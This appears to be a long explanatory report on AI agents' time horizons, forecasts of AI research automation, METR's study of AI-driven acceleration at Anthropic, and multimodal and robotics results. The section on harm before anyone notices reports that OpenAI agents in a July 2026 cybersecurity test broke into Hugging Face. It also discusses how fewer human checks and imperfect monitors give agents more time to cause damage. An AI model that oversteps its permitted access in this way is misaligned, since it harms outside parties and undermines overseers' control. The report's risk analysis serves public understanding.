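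METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown, but it is fitted to several generations of models, so a recent slowdown would take time to appear in it. The five-month doubling time inferred from the ECI since April could be an early sign of a slowdown, or just noise.

The effect of a shortage of computing power is hard to predict, because larger training runs alone can't explain the recent trend. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that a model needs roughly 90 times as much training computation to halve its error rate. In their simplest model, halving the error rate doubles an agent's horizon, the length of task it can complete. If training computation grew three to four times a year, the horizon would double only once every three or four years from that growth alone. Actual horizons have doubled in months, so most of the gain must have come from other sources, such as better training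 methods and agents' growing ability to repair mistakes. This makes a shortage of computing power less of a threat to progress, but nobody knows how long the other improvements will last.

Long tasks also provide feedback slowly. Even an agent working at five times human speed would need about 33 hours for a month-long task, compared with 12 minutes for an hour-long task. A company can run many attempts in parallel, but it still has to wait for them to finish before the model can learn from the results. It also cannot speed up feedback from outside the computer, such as whether a new research direction paid off.

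Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the answers. It cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* makes a similar point with a comparison to manufacturing, where solar panels and wind turbines both get cheaper as production grows, but at different rates. Agents might likewise improve at every kind of work, but take much longer to double their horizon in some kinds than in others.

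### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's first extrapolation underestimated the pace of progress because its seven-month doubling time was too long. In March 2025, METR projected that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if its results carried over to real software. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour, so doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of about four hours by April 2026. METR measured about 16 hours, which is two doublings more.

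AI 2027 made the opposite mistake. In 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read the faster line on the scenario's chart as an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and the commenter could not see how any model would reach eight times that in the remaining months. No model did, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of what the line showed.

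Mythos Preview reached four hours in April 2026, only about four months later than projected, but by then the projection was rising much faster than the measurements. It reached tasks several months long by late 2026. The ECI implies about nine hours for OpenAI's models, and even two months of work is 37 times as long as that.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that the current speed-up of AI research is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although horizons are far shorter than its chart projected. If both comparisons are right, AI can accelerate research substantially before it can reliably do month-long tasks, and AI 2027 would have overestimated the horizon needed for such a speed-up.

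METR's staff came closer. In an informal poll late in 2025, when the leading measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, 12 of them gave an average probability of 68% that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026. Ten gave an average of 29% for 32 hours, which implies a median forecast slightly above 20 hours. Mythos Preview reached an estimated horizon of about 16 hours within roughly six months of the poll. If Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is right, the newest models are near or above the 32 hours that the staff thought unlikely. The staff also gave about a 40% chance that the question would have no clear answer, mainly for lack of long enough tasks. That concern was borne out in May, when METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

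Cotra's forecasts are harder to judge. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after the release of Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours for METR's kind of software tasks. Todd's estimate falls within the original range. But if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from Mythos Preview's 16 hours, it would reach about 87 hours by the end of December, much nearer the revised forecast. If Todd's estimate is right, Cotra overreacted to one impressive model, but a horizon of 87 hours would make the revision a clear improvement.

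Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without needing people by the end of 2026. OpenAI wrote in November that humans were still central to AI development, so this is very unlikely to happen by then.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, now relies less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate programming, or whether any finite horizon would be. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. In August, the group therefore began to favour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. If uplift were 1.5 and the excess doubled every six months, uplift would be 2 after six months and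 3 after a year.

In November, the group concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. It defines this as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

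The group's simple extrapolations of the first milestone range from July 2027 to mid-2028. The mid-2028 date is based on staff reports of their own productivity, and a late-2027 date is based on Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks. The group's main model gives a median of February 2027 when the forecasters keep only simulated futures that match the present speed-up of 1.7. Before the new evidence, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The February date therefore comes from a small set of futures the forecasters had considered unlikely, so it deserves less weight than its precision suggests. The model gives later dates when they also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

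The group changed its mind mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Several of the group's methods depend on METR's estimate, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than if each used separate data. Another reason for caution is that Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after a single report, and a later report could move it back.

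Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, also moved towards earlier dates in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later in November, the researcher Ege Erdil expected a much longer wait.

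| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
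| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Differing definitions explain only some of these differences. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of something close to this milestone by the end of 2028, while the AI Futures Project gives a similar event 35% to 65% by the end of 2027. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, is a narrower event than AI reaching that level by any route. That may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Another likely source of disagreement is whether skill at verifiable tasks carries over to other work. Patel relies on mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, so a forecaster who doubts that the skill carries over has little reason to change their forecast as much as Patel did.

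None of the forecasts in the table is about month-long tasks. An agent could reliably finish month-long projects that people had specified and still choose poor research questions, so someone could consistently expect such an agent in 2027 and a superhuman researcher much later. OpenAI's future reports could test the trend on real jobs before either exists. OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours will grow to about ten hours in June 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or about five if it doubles every seven.

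## Why the milestone matters

Forecasters care about when the milestone is reached because of what they expect to follow. If agents can finish long tasks reliably, one person could direct far more work than today, and AI companies could use agents to develop better agents sooner. An agent that works alone for longer could also do more damage before anyone notices. Some of these consequences require very reliable agents, but others have already begun with agents that often fail.

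### Directing more work

Each task given to an agent takes a person time to explain and check. Longer tasks mean fewer handovers, so the same person can keep more work going at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies this argument to the company's own staff, who are delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and, Anthropic says, working faster as a result.

The size of the gain depends on how long the checking takes. Suppose a person needs *a* hours to explain a task and *b* hours of checking for every hour of human work in it. If the task would take a person *L* hours and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, each hour of supervision yields on average

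*pL* / (*a* + *bL*)

hours of finished work. The table assumes 15 minutes to explain a task and, except in the last row, six minutes of checking per hour of work.

| Length of task | Success rate | Finished work per hour of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 2.6 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 3.8 hours |
| 40 hours | 50% | 4.7 hours |
| 8 hours | 90% | 6.9 hours |
| 8 hours, checked twice as fast | 50% | 6.2 hours |

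Moving from one-hour to eight-hour tasks is worthwhile here even though the success rate falls from 90% to 50%. Beyond a day, making tasks longer adds little because checking already takes up most of the supervisor's time, so higher reliability or quicker checks would help more.

The usual objection is that a job is more than a set of tasks, since it also includes finding out what a client wants and deciding which project to drop. Suppose agents could do 24 hours of a 40-hour week. At 3.8 hours of finished work per hour of supervision, those 24 hours of work would take the person about six hours to supervise, and the person would finish the week's work 1.8 times as fast. Even an agent that needed no supervision would raise this only to 2.5 times, because the person would still have to do the other 16 hours. The share of work left to people may be large in many jobs, since none of the six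 models Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work met the standard for an employee.

By the same arithmetic, agents would have to take over at least 92% of a person's hours to make that person 12 times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

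People can be wrong about whether AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. The models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, but the developers' mistaken estimate is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

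Usage records are better evidence that delegation is growing. OpenAI reports that researchers at the 90th percentile used AI worth $23,000 a day at list prices in October, about twice the September figure. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, though people still supervised it.

People also seem to give agents less freedom than tests suggest they could handle. An Anthropic study from the time of Claude Opus 4.5, quoted by Ftrain, measured how long Claude Code worked in a single turn. Only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes, and the median was much shorter, although METR put the model's horizon at nearly five hours. Anthropic warned against comparing the two figures directly, partly because in practice Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. An agent working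 at five times human speed could do 3.5 hours of human work in 42 minutes, so the longest turns may have come fairly close to the horizon, but nearly all the others fell well short of it.

### Agents that help to build better agents

Delegating work to agents could have its largest effect in AI research, because that research produces better agents. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, in some economic models, automated research would compress many years of progress into months. Long-horizon capability matters here because an experiment is a long task. Someone has to write the code, start the training run, notice when it goes wrong, and interpret the result before planning the next experiment. When METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, it relied mainly on the model's performance on difficult long-horizon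 tasks.

Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, models it as a set of feedback loops whose strength depends on a product of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. In a simple loop, if a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output improves AI by 0.8%, the product is 0.4. The first 1% improvement then leads to another 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, with the shrinking gains adding up to about 1.7%. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last. Wu's rough calculations from existing data suggest that the loops are still too weak to sustain an acceleration by themselves but are getting stronger.

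How much AI raises research output is hard to measure. Trials that compare people with and without AI are becoming unreliable, as METR (2026) found when it repeated its developer study. Developers now expect so much from AI that the study probably missed the most active AI users, and lowering the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 avoids the problem because everyone has AI and only the model differs. METR estimates a speed-up of 1.8 times from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6. The speed-up over working without AI would be larger, provided Opus 4.6 helped at all. But METR chose the task in advance, and the task, making a training script run faster, has an obvious measure of success. A researcher who spends most of the week waiting for experiments or deciding which to run would gain less.

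### METR's study of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, METR conducted about 15 interviews and wrote a full report of around 100 pages.

Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models that were better than any the public had seen. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, which did not include the newest models. METR's overall judgment that the pace of progress had roughly doubled also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

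METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If progress is now twice as fast as before, then by simple addition it would be about 1.2 times as fast without that help. METR was confident that training computation had not begun to grow faster. 80,000 Hours explains that new data, extra hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't have sustained it for so long. The timing also fits, because the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. METR still thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and it describes the 80% figure as very uncertain.

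Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. The acceleration therefore came before agents could reliably do long research projects alone. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A company that waited for the long-task milestone before preparing for faster progress would probably be too late.

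The redactions make all of this difficult to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the problem in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. That is a reasonable argument for withholding methods, but it leaves the public unable to test the 80% figure. METR has some independence because it takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although AP notes that they give it access and tokens. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, a finding the company might have preferred to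 avoid.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Ord, who proposed the half-life theory of agents' failures, draws a lower estimate from the test scores. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that was redacted. That may be true, but readers would then have to accept the larger estimate because of evidence they can't see.

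Comparing Anthropic with its own past may also exaggerate the change. The speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the data convinced him that it was right. METR says its estimate could be too high because growth was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, and because the index consists mainly of verifiable tasks, so messier work may not have sped up as much. The estimate could also be too low. For example, scores on mathematics have hardly accelerated, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

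Another explanation is increased spending. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes sceptics who think that spending on computing power drives Anthropic's progress and is growing faster than that progress. METR's finding about training computation addresses only part of this objection, because a company can also spend more on experiments and on running agents. The heavy use of agents that METR credits with the acceleration costs money, so both explanations could be right.

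If Anthropic gets more help from AI only by spending much more on it, the acceleration in its progress will fade when spending can't keep up, but it could continue on a steady budget if each new model gives more help for the same money. Anthropic could help settle which is happening by publishing its spending on agents and experiments alongside its rate of progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes seriously the possibility that the acceleration compounds, and argues that a naive extrapolation would then reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. But a single year of faster progress can't show that the acceleration compounds, because a one-time jump to a higher steady rate would look much the same. METR saw no significant shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12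 months, but it isn't confident about this, since its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### Harm before anyone notices

METR studies long tasks because it aims to inform the public about the risks of advanced AI as well as its capabilities. A model that can do only a few minutes of work needs a person to plan any larger project and combine the pieces, and that person has many chances to notice something wrong. This protection weakens as models become able to finish longer tasks alone. A model's time horizon is therefore a rough measure of how large a harmful project it could complete without human help.

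Companies already use the limits of their models as a safety argument. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and badly framed. It still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and other later evidence indicated that the model couldn't do the research in key fields. Companies will lose this argument as horizons grow, and it is already harder to make because METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

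Long tasks appeal to managers because they need fewer handovers, but fewer handovers also mean fewer checks. This worries safety researchers because it gives an agent more time to do damage. If a harmful action starts at a random moment between two checks, it continues on average for half the interval, which is 15 minutes with a check every half hour and eight hours with a check every 16 hours. At five times human speed, an agent could do a 40-hour week of human work in those eight hours.

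In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, so the danger came from their number as well as their individual abilities.

Critics of the safety argument can fairly point out that task length is only one part of the risk. An agent that spends 11 days translating code on a sealed computer may be less dangerous than one that spends a minute with access to a company's bank account. Access controls, and software that watches an agent continuously when no person does, can offset some of the risk from longer tasks, but monitors still miss many mistakes until it is too late to correct them. Companies can also do more safety research. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and it grew significantly faster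 after the company's response to the Hugging Face incident.

### Which consequences need high reliability

A long time horizon at a 50% success rate is weak evidence that agents will soon replace employees whose work nobody checks, or do research in which they choose the questions, run the experiments and train their successors without people. Both require very high reliability. An unnoticed failure in the employee's job can cost far more than the agent saves, and an early mistake in the research could affect everything built on it because nobody would be there to catch it.

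Much of the speed-up in research does not require reaching the milestone. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions because they "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 89% of the time. The eight or so failures would matter little, provided someone could quickly recognise the good result. The same holds for code with thorough tests, which is one reason programming has changed before professions where checking is slow.

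Agents with only moderate success rates can also cause serious harm. Someone who uses them to attack many targets can ignore the failures, since one success may be enough. Accidents depend more on the number of runs than on the average quality of the work, so an agent can be reliable enough to be worth using long before it is reliable enough to run unsupervised. If an agent caused serious harm in one run out of 10,000, most users would never see a problem, but a company that ran it a million times would have about 100 incidents.

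## Multimodal generation and other advances that are harder to date

AI's ability to do long tasks has a measured, though imperfect, trend, but several other advances that people expect do not. The most discussed of these is multimodal generation, which means producing images, sound, video or simulated environments as well as text, ideally in one model. The safer claim about it is that pictures and videos will keep getting better, as they have for years. The more ambitious claim is that generating them will give models a new way to reason and plan, as writing out their reasoning did before. Nobody has a trend line for this second claim, and the evidence for it is mixed.

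### How models generate images, sound and video

A model can produce a picture much as it produces a sentence, by predicting tokens in sequence. A program called a tokenizer cuts each training picture into small patches and replaces every patch with a code from a fixed list. The model learns to predict the next code from the text and the codes before it, and a decoder turns the codes it generates into pixels. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, becomes 4,096 codes. Sound can become a sequence of codes too, each covering a small fraction of a second. This method fits easily into a language model, but the model can't change an early code when a later one doesn't match it.

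Diffusion works on the whole picture at once. During training, the developer adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, give the formula for flow matching, a common form of the method. The noisy picture at noise level *t* is

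*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) × *x*₀ + *t* × *ε*

where *x*₀ is the clean picture, *ε* is the noise, and *t* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise). The model learns to predict the difference *ε* − *x*₀. Multiplying that prediction by *t* and subtracting it from the noisy picture gives the model's best guess at the clean one.

For example, at a noise level of 0.75, a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4 becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. If the model correctly predicts the difference between noise and brightness, −1.2, its estimate is −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the original brightness. With real pictures the early estimates are blurry, so the model removes only a little noise before predicting again. Wan2.2, one of the video models that Newman and colleagues studied, takes 40 steps. A video model usually removes noise from all the frames of a clip together, which helps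 keep them consistent, and some models treat the soundtrack the same way.

A unified model combines these methods. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao et al., 2026) describes a widely used design in which one network predicts text token by token and makes images by flow matching. The network can write a sentence, draw a diagram and continue writing with the diagram in its context. A chat service that sends requests to a separate image generator may look the same to users, but its two models share little more than the wording of the request.

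The ambitious claim depends on that difference. If one network both draws and reasons, learning to draw might teach it things about the world that nobody writes down, such as how an object looks from behind. It might also use drawings as a scratchpad. Better-looking output does not guarantee either benefit. Video models can now produce highly realistic clips, but *ViDecide* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows the commercial model Seedance 2.5 reaching the target arrangement of a puzzle through physically impossible moves, which someone who looked only at the last frame would count as a success.

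### Solving puzzles by making a video

The best-known evidence for the ambitious claim comes from Google DeepMind. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the video model Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video it produced solved a task. For a maze, they asked for a video in which a red circle slides along the path to a green one. They analysed 18,384 videos, judging 12 per task by eye for 62 tasks and measuring performance systematically for seven more. Google had not trained Veo specifically for any of these tasks except removing noise.

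Veo 3 solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier. Allowing ten attempts raises the figure a great deal, since a model that succeeded in only 14% of single attempts would still solve 78% of the mazes within ten if they were all equally hard. The improvement over Veo 2 is still large, and Veo 3's developers were aiming at good video.

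Other results were weaker. In a test of visual analogies, Veo 3 did worse than the one-in-three success rate expected from guessing when the answer required reflecting or rotating a shape. Changing only the wording of the instruction changed its success rate at completing symmetrical patterns by 40 to 64 percentage points. Google's service also uses a language model to rewrite each instruction, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model, rather than Veo 3, probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture, so the rewriting doesn't explain Veo 3's maze results.

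Wiedemer and colleagues compared the frames of a video to the steps of written reasoning and called the process "chain-of-frames". Two later studies suggest that models plan across the steps of noise removal rather than across frames. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) reports that most of the planning happens there, and that several possible routes are visible at first before the weaker ones disappear. Newman and colleagues found that a model chooses its route while the video is still mostly noise. In 4-by-4 mazes, the pattern of movement after five of Wan2.2's 40 steps was already a 93% match for the final one. The studies differ on when the choice becomes final, but in both, the model works on the beginning and end of the route at the same time.

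That may be why long routes are hard for these models. Newman and colleagues found that success fell sharply once a route reached 12 steps, while the number of obstacles had little effect. In 10-by-10 mazes, the models solved 41% when the goal was in a random place and none when it was in the far corner. Generating several short videos, each starting from the last frame of the one before, raised success on long mazes from 7% to 67%. Part of that improvement comes from a separate program the method needs, which uses the locations of the goal and obstacles to discard bad routes early.

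Zhang and colleagues changed the training as well. Their model generates one segment at a time, determines when to stop, and is trained further on the moves it got wrong. They counted a video as a success only if it reached the goal without breaking any rules. Ordinary training on solved examples gave an average success rate of 23.3%, the best earlier method reached 67.8%, and theirs reached 83.8%. Their model also worked on larger puzzles than those it was trained on. The result shows that a video model can learn to carry out a plan of many steps. But this model was trained on 10,000 puzzles for each game and 5,000 for each planning task, so the result is much weaker evidence that a general video model will learn this skill without such training.

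Using a generator to help another model plan has worked less well. In *MindTopo* (2026), a language model that planned with pictures from GPT-Image-2 solved 62% of two-dimensional mazes but none of the One Stroke puzzles, where a rule applies to the whole sequence of moves. *MindTopo* also tested three video models on acting out plans, and none of their videos passed every rule check.

Keeping a long video consistent is a long-horizon problem, since each scene has to agree with everything before it. A 90-minute film needs 675 eight-second clips. If each clip had a 99% chance of fitting with the earlier ones, the whole film would have about a 0.1% chance of being consistent. If someone checked every clip and could replace each bad one once, the chance would rise to 93%. As with software, this works only when the checker notices the mistake in time. A door on the wrong side of a room may look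 fine until a scene an hour later contradicts it. Progress on long tasks and long videos may therefore depend on some of the same skills, such as keeping a record of what is already settled.

### Whether learning to draw improves understanding

Training a model to generate images should improve its answers about images if generating them teaches it about the world. Wu and colleagues tested this in a small model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The result depended on how much of the network the two skills shared. When they shared all of it, understanding improved slightly, from 60.7 to 61.8 on tests of visual and spatial skill, but the generated images got worse. When all image processing had its own part of the network, the generated images improved, but general understanding fell from 64.2 to 61.6. Giving only image generation its own part avoided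 both losses.

Drawing helped most where the two skills relied on the same knowledge. Training the model to draw geometric diagrams raised its score on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, from 59.9 to 65.4. As a control, Wu and colleagues trained another copy to describe the same diagrams in words, and it reached 63.6. More than half of the gain could therefore have come from seeing extra geometry, and the rest from drawing. On a second geometry test, the copy that wrote descriptions did slightly better than the one that drew. Joint training raised the average score on tests of three-dimensional understanding from 57.2 to 59.0.

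*Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from having a model generate depth maps, pictures that show how far away each point is. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) instead started with an image generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, and lightly trained it to answer questions about pictures by producing pictures. They concluded from its strong results that learning to generate images teaches general visual skills, much as learning to generate text teaches language skills.

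However, a model that can draw a fact can't always state it in words. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented 350 facts, such as the number on a fictional player's shirt. They trained three models to generate pictures showing these facts, but never stated the facts in words. The models drew the facts correctly 31% to 61% of the time, but answered written questions about them correctly only 9% to 20% of the time, compared with 16% for guessing. One model drew the right number in 88% of cases but never gave it in writing. Training on questions about half of the facts helped the models answer questions about some of the others, but not those involving numbers or written words.

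*When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Zhu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drawing as a scratchpad helps models solve six kinds of puzzle. Unified models did better on some easy puzzles when they first drew a helpful picture, but the benefit became unreliable as the puzzles got harder. When the researchers replaced the models' drawings with correct ones, most of the open unified models still solved almost nothing, so bad drawing wasn't the main problem. Qwen3.5-9B, which reads pictures but doesn't make them, made much better use of the correct drawings. A correct grid over the maze raised its success from 25% to 90% on easy mazes, but only from 0% to 6% on hard ones.

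These studies support a modest version of the ambitious claim, that training on images can teach a model something text doesn't, at least when the task and the images draw on the same knowledge. The gains are mostly a few points, but the models tested are far smaller than the leading ones, so a company with much more computing power might see a larger effect. Written reasoning also looked like a minor technique in small models before it became important in large ones. Many minor techniques never become important, though, so this precedent is only a reason to keep testing.

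### World models and robots

A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, made the idea familiar. It turned a written description into a scene that a user could move through in real time, at 24 frames a second, and kept the scene consistent for a few minutes. Unlike an ordinary video model, which produces a fixed clip, Genie 3 generated each new frame in response to the user's actions. An agent could in principle practise in such a world, or try out an action there before taking it in the real one.

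Robotics offers a practical test of whether this kind of prediction helps. Some robot controllers, called world-action models, build on video generation to predict what will happen and choose movements based on that prediction. Others go directly from camera images and an instruction to a movement. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Apple, compared both with a third approach, in which a general AI model controls a robot arm through a harness called AMP1. The harness let the model use cameras, write code and command the arm's movements, but it included no ready-made skills for grasping or placing, and the model had no practice on the tasks. The tests used RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, and 12 real-world tasks such as nesting cups and sorting tools.

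| Controller | RoboLab-120 | Real trials passed | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in AMP1 | 82.8% | 104 of 108 | 280 seconds |
| FLUX 3 Action, a world-action model | 42.9% | 49 of 108 | 44 seconds |
| π0.5, which goes directly from images to movements | 28.0% | 30 of 108 | 62 seconds |

The real trials somewhat favoured AMP1, because it could recover from errors that ended a trial for the other two. Without that ability it passed 94. It was also very slow, spending about three-quarters of its time reasoning while the arm stood still. Even so, a general model that Anthropic had not built to control robots clearly outperformed purpose-built controllers.

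Claude Fable 5.2 went further. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, which test precision, memory and long sequences of actions, among other abilities. Anthropic ran the benchmark itself and reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the new model scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, 39.4% for Opus 5.5 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. According to a statement quoted in thezvi, the model improved even on robot tasks for which it had never explicitly trained, though this wording does not make clear how much other robot data the training included.

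The harness matters here as much as in programming. Opus 5.5 scored 39.4% in Anthropic's test but 26.4% when Bagherieh and colleagues ran the same benchmark. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) found that models directing a simulated arm one movement at a time completed at most 5.5% of tasks. In AMP1, with the harness held fixed, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 35.2% of the RoboLab tasks and Opus 5.5 on 82.8%, a large gain between two generations of models. The difference between 5.5% and 82.8% should not be read as four months of progress, because the tasks and controls were different.

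Claude reads images, but it controlled these robots by writing text and code. Its results show that a model can plan physical actions well without generating pictures of what will happen. Such pictures might still help, but nobody has compared Fable 5.2 with a version that could also generate video of the scene.

### Three ways these advances could relate to long tasks

Multimodal generation and long-task ability could be largely independent. Agents translated Bun into another programming language without generating images, and Veo got better at mazes while its clips stayed eight seconds long. If the two are independent, a forecast for one is little help in predicting the other, and someone who expects month-long software tasks in 2027 needn't expect a breakthrough in video reasoning. The record so far fits this view well for software.

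Outside software, long tasks seem to depend more on vision. Many involve screens or objects, and an agent that misreads what it sees will make mistakes however well it plans. When Bagherieh and colleagues replaced Opus 5.5's camera images with written descriptions, its success rate on RoboLab-120 fell from 82.8% to 36.8%. METR also found far shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.2 suggest that this obstacle is shrinking. The model completed 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index, whose freelance projects include architecture and animation, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Its chart-reading score also rose, from 44.8% to 73.4%. The two gains may share other causes, so they don't prove that better vision improved the model's work.

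The ability to read images is not yet enough for reliable computer use. On OSWorld 2.1, a computer-use test, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% with partial credit, but thezvi reports about 55% when every part of a task has to be right. These results establish the value of reading images accurately. The case that an agent also needs to generate images is much weaker, except where the job is to deliver a picture or a film.

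Long-task ability could also lead to the other advances. If agents can run research projects alone, they can try many designs for unified models or world models and keep the ones that work. This is plausible because much of that research has quick, automatic tests, such as whether a video breaks the rules of a maze. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed also supports this. But agents may choose research directions poorly. OpenAI's researchers say that agents lack research taste, and a new paradigm may begin with an idea that scores badly on existing tests.

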